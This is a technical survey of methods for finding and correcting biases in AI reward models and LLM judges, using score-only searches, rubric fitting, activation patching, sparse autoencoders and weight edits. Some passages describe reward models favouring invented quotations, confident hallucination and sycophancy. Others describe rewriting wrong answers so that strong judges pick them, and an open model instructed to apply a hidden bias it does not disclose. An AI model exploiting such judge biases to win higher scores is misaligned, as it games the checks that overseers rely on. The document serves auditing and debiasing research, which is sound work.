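A more worrying finding is that, on questions about made-up events, the search proposed adding a brief quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, a user asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly let players on different devices play together. The original answer said it couldn't verify this. The rewrite added an invented statement from the game's developer that there were "No crossplay changes."

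Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for invented details and wrote that attribute by hand. Adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. The search had therefore found a special case of a broader bias, and a person had to recognise the broader one.

Some of the other candidates may have a simpler explanation. In several of the printed pairs, the original is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence, for example about seeking support from a mental health professional. The reward model might favour almost any sentence added to such a short answer. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length would test this.

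### How much does the evolutionary search miss?

Wang and colleagues tested this by planting biases in a reward model. They chose three attributes that a simple text-matching rule can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. For each one, they raised the reward of answers that had it by a fixed amount, added random noise to all the rewards, and checked whether the first round of proposals included it.

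The language model often proposed the planted bias, even when the noise almost hid it. If the proposals barely depend on the rewards, the model is probably listing traits that it finds in the answers or already associates with bias. All three planted attributes are well-known habits of chatbots, so they are easy to guess. An obscure planted preference would have been a harder test.

The success rate depended much more on how common the attribute was. It was highest when many answers had the attribute and many did not. The first round can only yield candidate attributes that appear in the sampled answers, so finding rare ones depends on the later variations.

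Wang and colleagues compared five, three and one rounds of variation, proposing 320 attributes in each case. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any results to compare.

Their tests with planted biases covered only the first round, so they did not measure how often the full search would find a planted bias like triple spaces.

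### Writing a rubric that imitates the reward model

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) introduce Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which searches for a written rubric that makes an LLM judge agree with the reward model, rather than testing attributes one at a time. The rubric then serves as a description of what the reward model scores highly.

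For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability that the first is better, and the judge does the same after reading the rubric. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probabilities. KL divergence is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better, the divergence for that pair is 0.09 when the judge gives it 60% and 0.53 when the judge gives it 30%.

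A language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write rubrics like those that produced the closest agreement. The language model's instructions for the next round also include feedback on what worked. Training ran for up to 1,000 steps.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two of OpenAI's own reward models. The first was trained on the preferences of Population A, who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and the second on those of Population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

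| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Concrete deliverables, a confident tone, accepting the user's premise | Exact compliance with instructions, short refusals, a single clarifying question when needed |
| Penalised | Refusing to guess, abstract explanations | Invented specifics, false claims of having done something, menus of options |

A rubric for Population A described concrete deliverables as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues warn that training against this reward model could increase hallucination and flattery. They also caution that the two populations saw different prompts and answers, so taste alone doesn't explain the differences between the rubrics.

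In another experiment, they applied ARGO to a reward model for web pages. The rubric put content and visual layout ahead of whether the page worked, and in one comparison the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons. A standard battery for chat answers would never test for this bias.

On held-out pairs for Population A, the best rubrics reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% when ARGO trained on the users' original choices instead of the reward model's scores. Chance is 50%, so the rubrics capture much of the reward model's behaviour but also miss much of it. ARGO also produces one rubric per domain, so averaging could easily hide a preference that appears only in how-to guides.

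The rubric also describes the reward model only in combination with the judge. If both favour bold text to the same degree, a rubric that doesn't mention bold will reproduce the preference perfectly, because the judge already has it. ARGO will therefore tend to leave out biases that the judge shares with the reward model. A good rubric may also contain lines that have no effect, so an auditor should treat each line as a hypothesis and test it on the reward model with counterfactual pairs.

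### Training a model to explain preferences

RewardExplainer, the method from He and colleagues, tests each proposed trait by adding it to one answer and removing it from another. It also uses the results to train the model that proposes the traits. This small open model first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs of answers. It then proposes several sets of traits for each of 4,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4-mini makes the rewrites that test them. Traits that pass both tests become examples of good explanations, and the rest become examples of bad ones. Training with direct preference optimisation then teaches the model to favour the good examples.

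The table shows the percentage of traits that passed each test before and after this second stage, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer. The last column gives the result for GPT-4o without any training.

| Reward model | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 45.0 → 65.3 | 42.5 → 58.6 | 32.3 → 48.4 | 35.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 39.8 → 59.4 | 35.0 → 51.7 | 27.1 → 41.4 | 35.0 |
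| RM-Mistral-7B | 48.5 → 55.8 | 46.5 → 53.3 | 38.0 → 42.9 | 38.1 |

Training helped in every case, and a trained four-billion-parameter model explained the scores better than GPT-4o. But more than half of the trained model's explanations still failed at least one test. The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit to an irrelevant trait were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about a quarter of irrelevant traits would pass both tests.

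Some of the successes may be credited to the wrong trait. In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the trait was answering directly before giving context. The original answer was muddled and mentioned cattle having "wings or the ability to fly". The rewrite opened with "No—cattle cannot fly", and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The new opening made the answer more direct, but it also stated the correct answer clearly, which the original had not done.

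To find biases, He and colleagues kept traits that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six biases, including unnecessary padding, repeating the user's details back to them, and precise statements of uncertainty, such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an estimate without any basis for the figure.

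They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these traits. Its accuracy on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. This suggests that at least some of the traits had affected its choices.

RewardExplainer only describes differences between two existing answers. It can't detect a preference for a feature that both answers share or both lack, so it would be unlikely to find a preference for triple spaces.

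### Scoring every one-token answer

The evolutionary search, ARGO and RewardExplainer all rely on a language model to put candidate traits into words. Christian and colleagues avoided this by testing every possible answer, which is feasible if the answer is a single token. They had ten open reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and those based on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. They call the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal.

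Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" scored second to last. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves.

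They also found that common words tended to score higher in eight of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, and in five after accounting for how positive each word was. Very few auditors would have thought to test for a word-frequency bias.

The wording of the question also affected the scores. When Christian and colleagues asked instead for the worst thing ever, the ranking did not simply reverse, because many tokens scored badly on both questions and some evasive answers, such as "depends", scored well on both.

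The difference between Llama and Gemma persisted when Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had already sorted into categories. On positive questions, reward models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4). The language models underlying the reward models showed the same pattern even before any training on preferences.

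Scoring every token in the vocabulary removes the need to guess which biases to test for, but it only covers one-token answers. It can't reveal biases towards length, lists or flattery, which all need more than one token. With a vocabulary of 256,000, testing every two-token answer would mean scoring about 65 billion answers. To study longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method that needs gradients, and therefore white-box access.

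### Searching a closed judge

All four methods can work from scores alone, but that doesn't make them equally practical for an API judge.

| Method | What it needs from the target | Main cost | Tried on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Scores or verdicts on rewritten answers | Rewriting, and calls to a second judge | No, only Skywork-V2 |
| ARGO | A preference between two answers, ideally as a probability | Running a judge on many pairs for every candidate rubric | Yes, by OpenAI on its own reward models |
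| RewardExplainer | Scores on original and rewritten answers | Rewriting, plus about 3.5 hours on one A100 GPU to train a small explainer | No |
| One-token search | A fine-grained score for every token | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per question | No |

Wang and colleagues say that calls to Claude are their main expense. On their schedule, one topic involves up to about 11,000 rewrites if each attribute gets one answer per prompt, and Claude compares most of these with the originals. Using GPT-6 Sol as the rewriter and GPT-6.1 Sol as the second judge would cost up to about $160 per topic at September 2026 prices, if the calls were as long as those in the example audit. If the target were an API judge at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, grading the rewrites would add about $80 per topic. Twenty topics would then cost about $4,700, compared with $199 for the example audit of five known biases.

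An API judge's noisy grades would also make the search less sensitive, because each attribute gets only 16 or 32 prompts per round. With 32 pairs and gaps with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a test has 80% power only for shifts of about 0.74 points or more, so a bias of 0.2 points could easily drop out in an early round. An auditor could use more prompts per attribute, but the cost would rise in proportion.

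Testing every token would suit an API judge even less. At GPT-6.1 Sol prices and 500 output tokens per call, 256,000 grades would cost about $1,300 for the output alone. A ten-point scale would also sort the 256,000 answers into only ten groups, with no way to rank the answers within a group. Grading just the 263 words about achievement and relationships on all 54 questions would cost about $70, but the auditor would again be testing a fixed list.

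The best evidence that a search can work on closed models comes from a related task. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that made yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Four were closed: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

A language model read 30 applications from each dataset, without seeing the decisions, and proposed attributes that might affect them. Another model wrote versions of each application with and without the attribute, and a quality check removed 42% of the attributes because their rewrites also changed something else. The search tested the rest on growing samples and stopped early when the result was clear or further testing looked futile, which saved about a third of the calls.

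The search found preferences on gender and race that other researchers had already found by hand, and some that those researchers had not tested for. For example, the open model QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Most of the effects were small. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, across 2,500 applications.

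Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search by instructing an open model to apply a secret bias. The search found 85% of these biases and got the direction right every time. All its misses came from a filter that removes attributes the model mentions as reasons for its decision. The filter suits their purpose of finding biases that a model doesn't disclose. An auditor measuring a judge would probably turn it off, since a judge that openly rewards flattery is still biased.

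A cheaper option is to search a small open model and test the findings on the closed one. *BiasScope* describes this approach. The search starts with seven known biases and adds them to the wrong answers in a set of pairs. When a judge picks one of these answers, it has to explain its choice, and a larger model reads the explanation and suggests new biases. The search keeps any bias that increases the judge's error rate on questions with known correct answers. This standard is weak because a tiny increase could be due to chance. 48 biases met it for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was barely more accurate than random guessing to begin with.

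Ten of the biases found in that small model still led much stronger models to choose wrong answers. The researchers used these biases to rewrite wrong answers, and kept 1,178 pairs that Qwen3-32B had judged wrongly in both orders and that people had checked. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of these pairs, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so in 20.4%. Keeping only pairs that Qwen3-32B had misjudged raised these rates, so they don't measure how often the biases change GPT-4o's verdicts in normal use. They do show that an open model can supply useful candidate biases.

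### Using one AI judge as the standard for another

The evolutionary search misses any bias that its second judge shares with the reward model, and even a small shared bias can be enough.

Suppose people choose answers with a certain trait 40% of the time. A second judge with a small bias towards the trait, worth 0.5 on the log-odds scale, would choose them 52% of the time. J(A) would then be above 0.5, and the search would not report the trait however strongly the reward model favoured it. Conversely, if people choose answers with a trait 55% of the time and the second judge has an equally small bias against it, the judge will choose them 43% of the time. The search may then report the reward model's preference for the trait as a bias, even though most people share that preference.

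In the extreme case, an auditor might use the same model as both target and standard. If the auditor measures both preferences as win rates on the same pairs, an attribute would count as a bias only if it won both more than half the time and less than half the time, so the search could find nothing but noise. Using two models from the same company, or two trained on similar data, would cause a milder version of the same problem.

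Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. They print examples so that readers can see that the biases they found are undesirable, and triple spaces and invented quotations clearly are. But these examples can only show that the reported biases are real, and the main danger is the biases that the search missed. Step 4 also discards well-liked attributes in every round, so the search stops exploring variations of a shared bias long before the final test.

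Some evidence suggests that such sharing could happen in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork model that the evolutionary search examined were both highly susceptible to several biases. Formatting affected Claude most, leading it to abandon 22.1% of its correct choices. The two models didn't necessarily have the same biases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better, but formatting is an obvious candidate for a bias that this search could miss.

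The other methods don't rely on a second judge's taste, but each has a limitation. BiasScope uses questions with known correct answers, so it can't test most matters of style. He et al. use human choices, but a human choice applies to a whole answer. If the reward model prefers a confident but incomplete answer and the human prefers the complete one, their disagreement doesn't show that the human objected to the confidence. Arcuschin et al. report every consistent effect and leave people to decide which ones are inappropriate.

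An auditor could combine this last approach with the evolutionary search by dropping Claude from the early rounds and keeping the attributes that raise the reward most. A person would then read ten example pairs for each of the top 20 attributes, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes per pair. Many of these attributes would probably be ordinary virtues, such as accuracy and relevance, because a good reward model should favour those. A second judge would still be useful for sorting the attributes from worst to best, as long as the person reads all of them.

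## What can be measured inside a reward model?

An auditor with a reward model's weights can follow the whole calculation that produces a score. The auditor can observe the network by reading how much each part adds to the score, or intervene by changing a part and recording how the score changes. Observing takes much less computation, but only an intervention can show that a part causes a bias.

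### Splitting a score into parts

The last step of the calculation is r = w·h + b. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in the last activation h by the matching number in the reward direction w and adds up the results.

In a transformer, the type of network behind these reward models, h is itself a sum. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which starts with the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Nadaf uses this to split the reward:

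r = w·(embedding) + Σ [w·(attention output) + w·(MLP output)] + b

The sum runs over all the layers, so a model with 32 layers has 64 of these components. Their contributions, plus those of the embedding and b, add up exactly to the score.

Many models also rescale the running total just before applying w. For a given answer, this multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so the contributions still sum to the score. But the factor depends on the total, so removing one component would slightly change the contributions of the others.

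A toy network has three components, activations of two numbers each, w = (1, 0) and b = 0. We can ignore the embedding. The network scores a plain answer at 1.32 and the same answer with bold text at 1.73.

| Component | Output, plain | Output, bold | Contribution, plain | Contribution, bold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.50, 0) | (0.50, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Middle | (0.80, 0) | (1.21, 0) | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.41 |
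| Late | (0.02, 0) | (0.02, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | (1.32, 0) | (1.73, 1) | 1.32 | 1.73 | 0.41 |

The early component detects the asterisks that mark bold text and records them as a 1 in the second number. This doesn't affect the score directly, because w gives the second number zero weight. But the 1 causes the middle component to add 0.41 to the first number, which does affect the score.

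### Four ways to measure the parts

**Layer projection** applies w to the running total after each layer, as if the network ended there. Nadaf calls this the Reward Lens. Comparing two answers this way shows the layer after which a gap between their scores appears. In the toy example, the gap is 0 after the early component and 0.41 after the middle one. The preference therefore appears to arise in the middle component, although the early component had already determined it.

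**Component attribution** measures the contributions listed in the table. It attributes the whole gap to the middle component and none to the early one. Like layer projection, it does not intervene on the model's computation.

**Activation patching** intervenes while the network runs on one answer, replacing a component's output with its output for the other answer. The rest of the network then continues from the replaced output. Putting activations from the worse answer into the run on the better one tests whether a component is necessary for the higher score, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. Nadaf's library can also replace an output with zeros.

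Suppose that the late component in the toy example is a backup, which supplies the 0.41 if the record of bold text is present but the middle component hasn't added anything for it. Patching from the plain answer into the bold one then gives these results:

| Component | Share of the gap by attribution | Fall in score when patched |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.41 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 0 |

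Patching the early component erases the record, so neither the middle nor the late component adds the 0.41. Patching the middle component changes nothing, because the late component compensates. Both measurements are correct, but they identify entirely different components as important.

**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) look for more readable units than whole components. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of many possible directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is a feature, and people can often tell what activates it. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, then

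h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + constant, and so r ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant

Each unit of a feature's activity adds w·dᵢ points to the score. If a bold-text feature has an activity of 2 and w·dᵢ is 0.2, the feature adds 0.4 points. An auditor can calculate w·dᵢ for every feature without running the reward model again. The result is approximate because the SAE loses some information. If the SAE was trained on an earlier layer, the result also misses any effect that passes through later layers. Besides observing features, an auditor can intervene on one by setting it to zero and rerunning the rest of the network.

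The table gives Nadaf's running times for an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model on one A100 GPU.

| Measurement | Observes or intervenes? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer projection | Observes | About 5 seconds per pair |
| Component attribution | Observes | About 10 seconds per pair |
| Activation patching | Intervenes | About 30 minutes per pair for all 64 components |
| SAE features | Observes, unless the auditor changes a feature | 8 to 24 hours to train an SAE for one layer |

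### Where preferences form in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf applied layer projection to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. The pairs covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each pair, Nadaf recorded the depth in the network at which the score gap first reached half its final size.

In Skywork this happened 90% to 93% of the way through on average, at about layer 29 of 32. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, at 64% to 78%, and varied much more between pairs. Nadaf attributes the difference to how ArmoRM combines its 19 ratings, with weights that depend on the prompt.

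The measurement itself may explain some of it. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses the average of its 19 directions, which only approximates how the model calculates a score. The late figure for Skywork shows only when the preference becomes visible along w. Earlier layers may already hold the information in a form that w does not capture, like the record of bold text in the toy example.

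Attribution also assigned large contributions to the end of the network. The final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it were in the top ten nearly as often. An auditor relying on attribution would therefore look for biases in the last few layers.

### Attribution did not predict patching

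Nadaf tested that conclusion by patching all 64 components and comparing the size of each effect with the size of the component's attribution. If attribution identified the components that matter, the rank correlation between the two would be strongly positive.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
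| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the final MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31 points, although its attribution was unremarkable.

Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. The 64 data points are components of one network processing that pair, so they provide little evidence about how the result would vary between pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, only the correlation of −0.445 is statistically significant, and even that result assumes the components are independent. Patching 200 pairs would take about 100 hours on the same GPU, which is feasible for a serious audit and would give a much better estimate.

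Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Other paths can compensate for a missing late component, but nothing can replace the early processing that every later layer depends on. The toy example shows that this can happen. However, redundancy can't explain the result for the final MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. If the final MLP added 5.60 points more to one answer than to the other, swapping its outputs should have changed the score by roughly that much, apart from the effect of rescaling.

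One possible explanation is that the final MLP adds a similar amount to both answers' scores, so it would have a large attribution in each, but swapping its outputs would make little difference. Another is that the two answers have different lengths. The score depends on the activation at the last token, so a swap that doesn't line up the two last tokens could leave the final MLP's contribution unchanged.

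The large early effects are also hard to interpret. An effect of 30.31 points is almost five times Skywork's average score gap of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. Replacing the first MLP's output combines the words of one answer with MLP output computed from another, a combination that did not occur in training. The score may have moved because the patch disrupted the network rather than because the first MLP encodes the preference. Nadaf's library includes a version of patching that flags activations far outside the normal range.

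These results are a good reason not to treat attribution as evidence of cause, but they are much weaker evidence about which layers of Skywork produce its preferences.

### Editing as a test of cause

If a feature causes a bias, removing the feature should reduce the bias and leave the model's other judgments mostly intact. Researchers usually present such edits as repairs, but the edits also test whether a feature found by internal measurement causes the bias.

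A successful edit is more informative than a failed one. In the toy example, removing the middle component would have no effect, even though it normally supplies the whole preference for bold text. Edits also need controls, as score-only tests do, to check that they haven't damaged the model.

Several of these studies use RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones and varies the style of both, from short plain text to longer text with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard split. A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three, so the difference between Easy and Hard accuracy gives a rough measure of style bias. A drop in Normal accuracy indicates damage to the model.

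### Removing formatting features

*SteerRM* edits SAE features that respond to Markdown formatting. To find them, it has GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove only the formatting. It selects ten features from the first ten layers that are consistently more active in the formatted versions. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3, which makes sense because detecting asterisks is simple. While the reward model scores an answer, the method sets the ten features to zero and passes the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer.

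Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The difference between Easy and Hard narrowed from 41.9 points to 29.5, so the ten features seem to cause part of the style bias, though most of it remains. Some of what remains is probably a preference for length, which these features don't represent.

Part of the change might come from the SAE itself. The researchers used SAEs trained on the original language model, and passing a reward model's activations through them changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, even with no features removed. Comparing the edited model with one whose activations pass through the SAE with no features removed would isolate the effect of the ten features.

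Features found in one model can make another less accurate. Applying Skywork's formatting features to the Tulu reward model raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered Easy from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. The edited Tulu model did better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style than when the right answer did, so the edit had also reversed the bias. With features selected for Tulu itself, Normal accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

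*SteerRM* also tested a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. The researchers conclude that formatting and content are too entangled to separate without an SAE. But this edit subtracts the same vector from every answer, including plain ones, which pushes them into an unusual state. A fairer comparison would have removed only the part of each activation that lies along the formatting direction.

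### Fixing neurons at their median

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) introduce CIRM, a method that works on individual neurons, the single numbers that make up activations. It covers five attributes: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. They used 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity at the last token correlated most strongly with each attribute. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces these neurons' values with their medians, so the values no longer vary with the attribute.

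This makes the edit a useful check on the correlations. A neuron may track length perfectly without affecting the score, and holding its value constant will then leave the score unchanged.

Shinoda and colleagues edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a two-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. They compared CIRM with a score-only correction that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. The table shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench before and after each change.

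| Change | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SteerRM*, average of six models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 | 41.9 → 29.5 |
| CIRM on GRM | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 | 41.0 → 38.6 |
| CIRM on FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 39.9 |
| Length correction on GRM | 86.7 → 69.5 | 71.5 → 70.2 | 45.7 → 67.0 | 41.0 → 2.6 |
| Length correction on FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 38.6 → −20.4 |

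CIRM slightly reduced the style bias in GRM and slightly increased it in FsfairX. A model that stops rewarding style has to lose accuracy on Easy, where rewarding style helped it pick the right answer. CIRM avoided that loss mainly because it barely changed the bias, though Shinoda and colleagues count its stable Easy accuracy as an advantage over the length correction. The length correction almost eliminated the bias in GRM and lowered accuracy on Normal by 1.3 points, but it overcorrected FsfairX so far that the model scored plainer answers higher.

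The effects also varied by attribute. When GRM chose between answers for a training set, it picked the one with more exclamation marks in 61.9% of pairs, down from 67.6%. For bold text, the share fell only from 65.3% to 65.0%. Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, as *SteerRM*'s features were, but these results give little reason to think that the neurons cause much of either model's bias.

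CIRM's results were somewhat better in training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 41.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark after training on choices made by the edited GRM, compared with 37.5% after training on the original GRM's choices. The edited GRM didn't lead to shorter answers, though, so it isn't clear that reduced length bias explains the improvement.

### Editing the last step

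An auditor can avoid most of the network's complexity by editing only its last step, where the calculation is linear. Fein and colleagues found a direction for length by subtracting the average last activation for concise correct solutions from the average for wordy ones. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, they remove it from each answer's activation by replacing h with h − (p·h)p. This is the same as editing the reward direction, because

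w·[h − (p·h)p] = [w − (w·p)p]·h

The edited model gives no reward for movement along p. More generally, the edit can have a strength λ:

w′ = w − λ(w·p)p

Suppose moving one unit along p originally added 0.4 points. With λ = 0.5 it adds 0.2 points, and with λ = 1 it adds nothing. A strength above 1 turns the preference into a penalty, so with λ = 2.5 the same move subtracts 0.6 points.

Fein and colleagues used λ = 1 for length. They found the direction using school mathematics problems and tested it on RewardBench 2, a broader version of RewardBench. In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In one Skywork model, it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, which is the right direction because that model had overcorrected and penalised wordy correct solutions. Average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

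This also weakens the argument that an SAE is necessary. Fein and colleagues also used simple average differences, but they removed only the matching part of each activation, and accuracy did not fall sharply.

The same approach failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues found no edit that reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with information the model needs.

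In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) removed several directions at once. They built a set of legal and compliance answers in which GPT-5-mini had introduced a single flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats, while keeping the length about the same. For each type of flaw, they averaged the activation differences from pairs in which the reward model had preferred the flawed answer, then removed these directions from w. Accuracy on held-out pairs with the same types of flaw rose by more than 20 points on average across eight models. Accuracy on other types of flaw changed little, but fell slightly in three of the models.

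Liu and colleagues also estimated a general style direction by comparing the longest and shortest answers. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full set of directions raised it by 16.7 points. So the models' preference for these flawed answers can't be just a preference for longer or more elaborate writing.

The edit strengths complicate this interpretation. The chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so all eight edited models penalised the directions they had previously rewarded. Part of the improvement may come from this new penalty. The improvement shows that the directions help distinguish flawed answers from good ones, which is slightly different from showing how much of the original error they caused.

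### Choosing edits with BiasReducer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, presents a later method that also edits only w. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. An SAE-like network learns a measure of each attribute from ordinary answer pairs and, for most attributes, controlled rewrites. The method then finds the direction in which activations vary with that measure and tries different edit strengths. It keeps the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

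For a new dataset, BiasReducer uses only the answers and their scores to choose which attributes to edit, without labels for which answers are better. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for five reward models with several edits combined.

| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven style biases | 67.0 | 73.9 |

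In all three tests, the style or attribute being tested favours the worse answer. Arena-StyleConflict, for example, consists of 1,000 real pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer although the longer one had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The tests therefore show that the edits reduced the influence of style, but not whether they overcorrected. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection against overcorrection, and results on RM-Bench's Easy and Normal splits would help show whether it occurred.

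Training results give some evidence that the edits kept useful information. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate their answers. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality rating was 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's answers had almost the same quality with either version, but with the edited one they were less sycophantic and their length was 291 words instead of 318.

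A feature can track an attribute well without its direction capturing how the attribute affects the score, which matters for measuring bias with an SAE. In BiasReducer's comparison, editing w along the SAE-like network's own direction for an attribute raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three tests, while editing w along the direction in which activations vary with the attribute raised accuracy by 6.0 to 15.7 points.

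The more effective direction is also less specific. At full strength, editing along it removes any linear relationship between the score and the measured attribute in the training data. Confounding is therefore a problem here, as it is for naive comparisons of scores. For example, an edit for length may also remove some of the reward for information. Finding the direction from counterfactual pairs would reduce the problem if the rewriter changed little besides the attribute.

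### Tracing features to training data, or building them in

Researchers can also test a feature by changing the reward model's training data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from three-quarters of the way through a reward model and identified 32 features related to safety. They used these features to rank the training pairs, reversed the human choice in the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, and trained new reward models on the altered data.

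Reversing 0.5% of the pairs lowered a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 92.3% to 83.1%, while its chat accuracy stayed at about 89%. Reversing the same number of random pairs did no harm, so the features had clearly identified data that mattered for safety. However, this experiment only shows how training data shaped the new models. Editing the 32 features directly would test whether the original model uses them to calculate a score.

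SARM, from Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, makes the features part of the reward model. It cuts off a language model halfway through, passes the last token's activation through an SAE encoder, and calculates the score as

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. No later layers can compensate for a change or pass on indirect effects, so changing a weight has a known effect on every score. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, rewards for safe answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of other rewards hardly changed. The 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above the 71.8 of a larger Skywork model, so the design doesn't have to cost accuracy.

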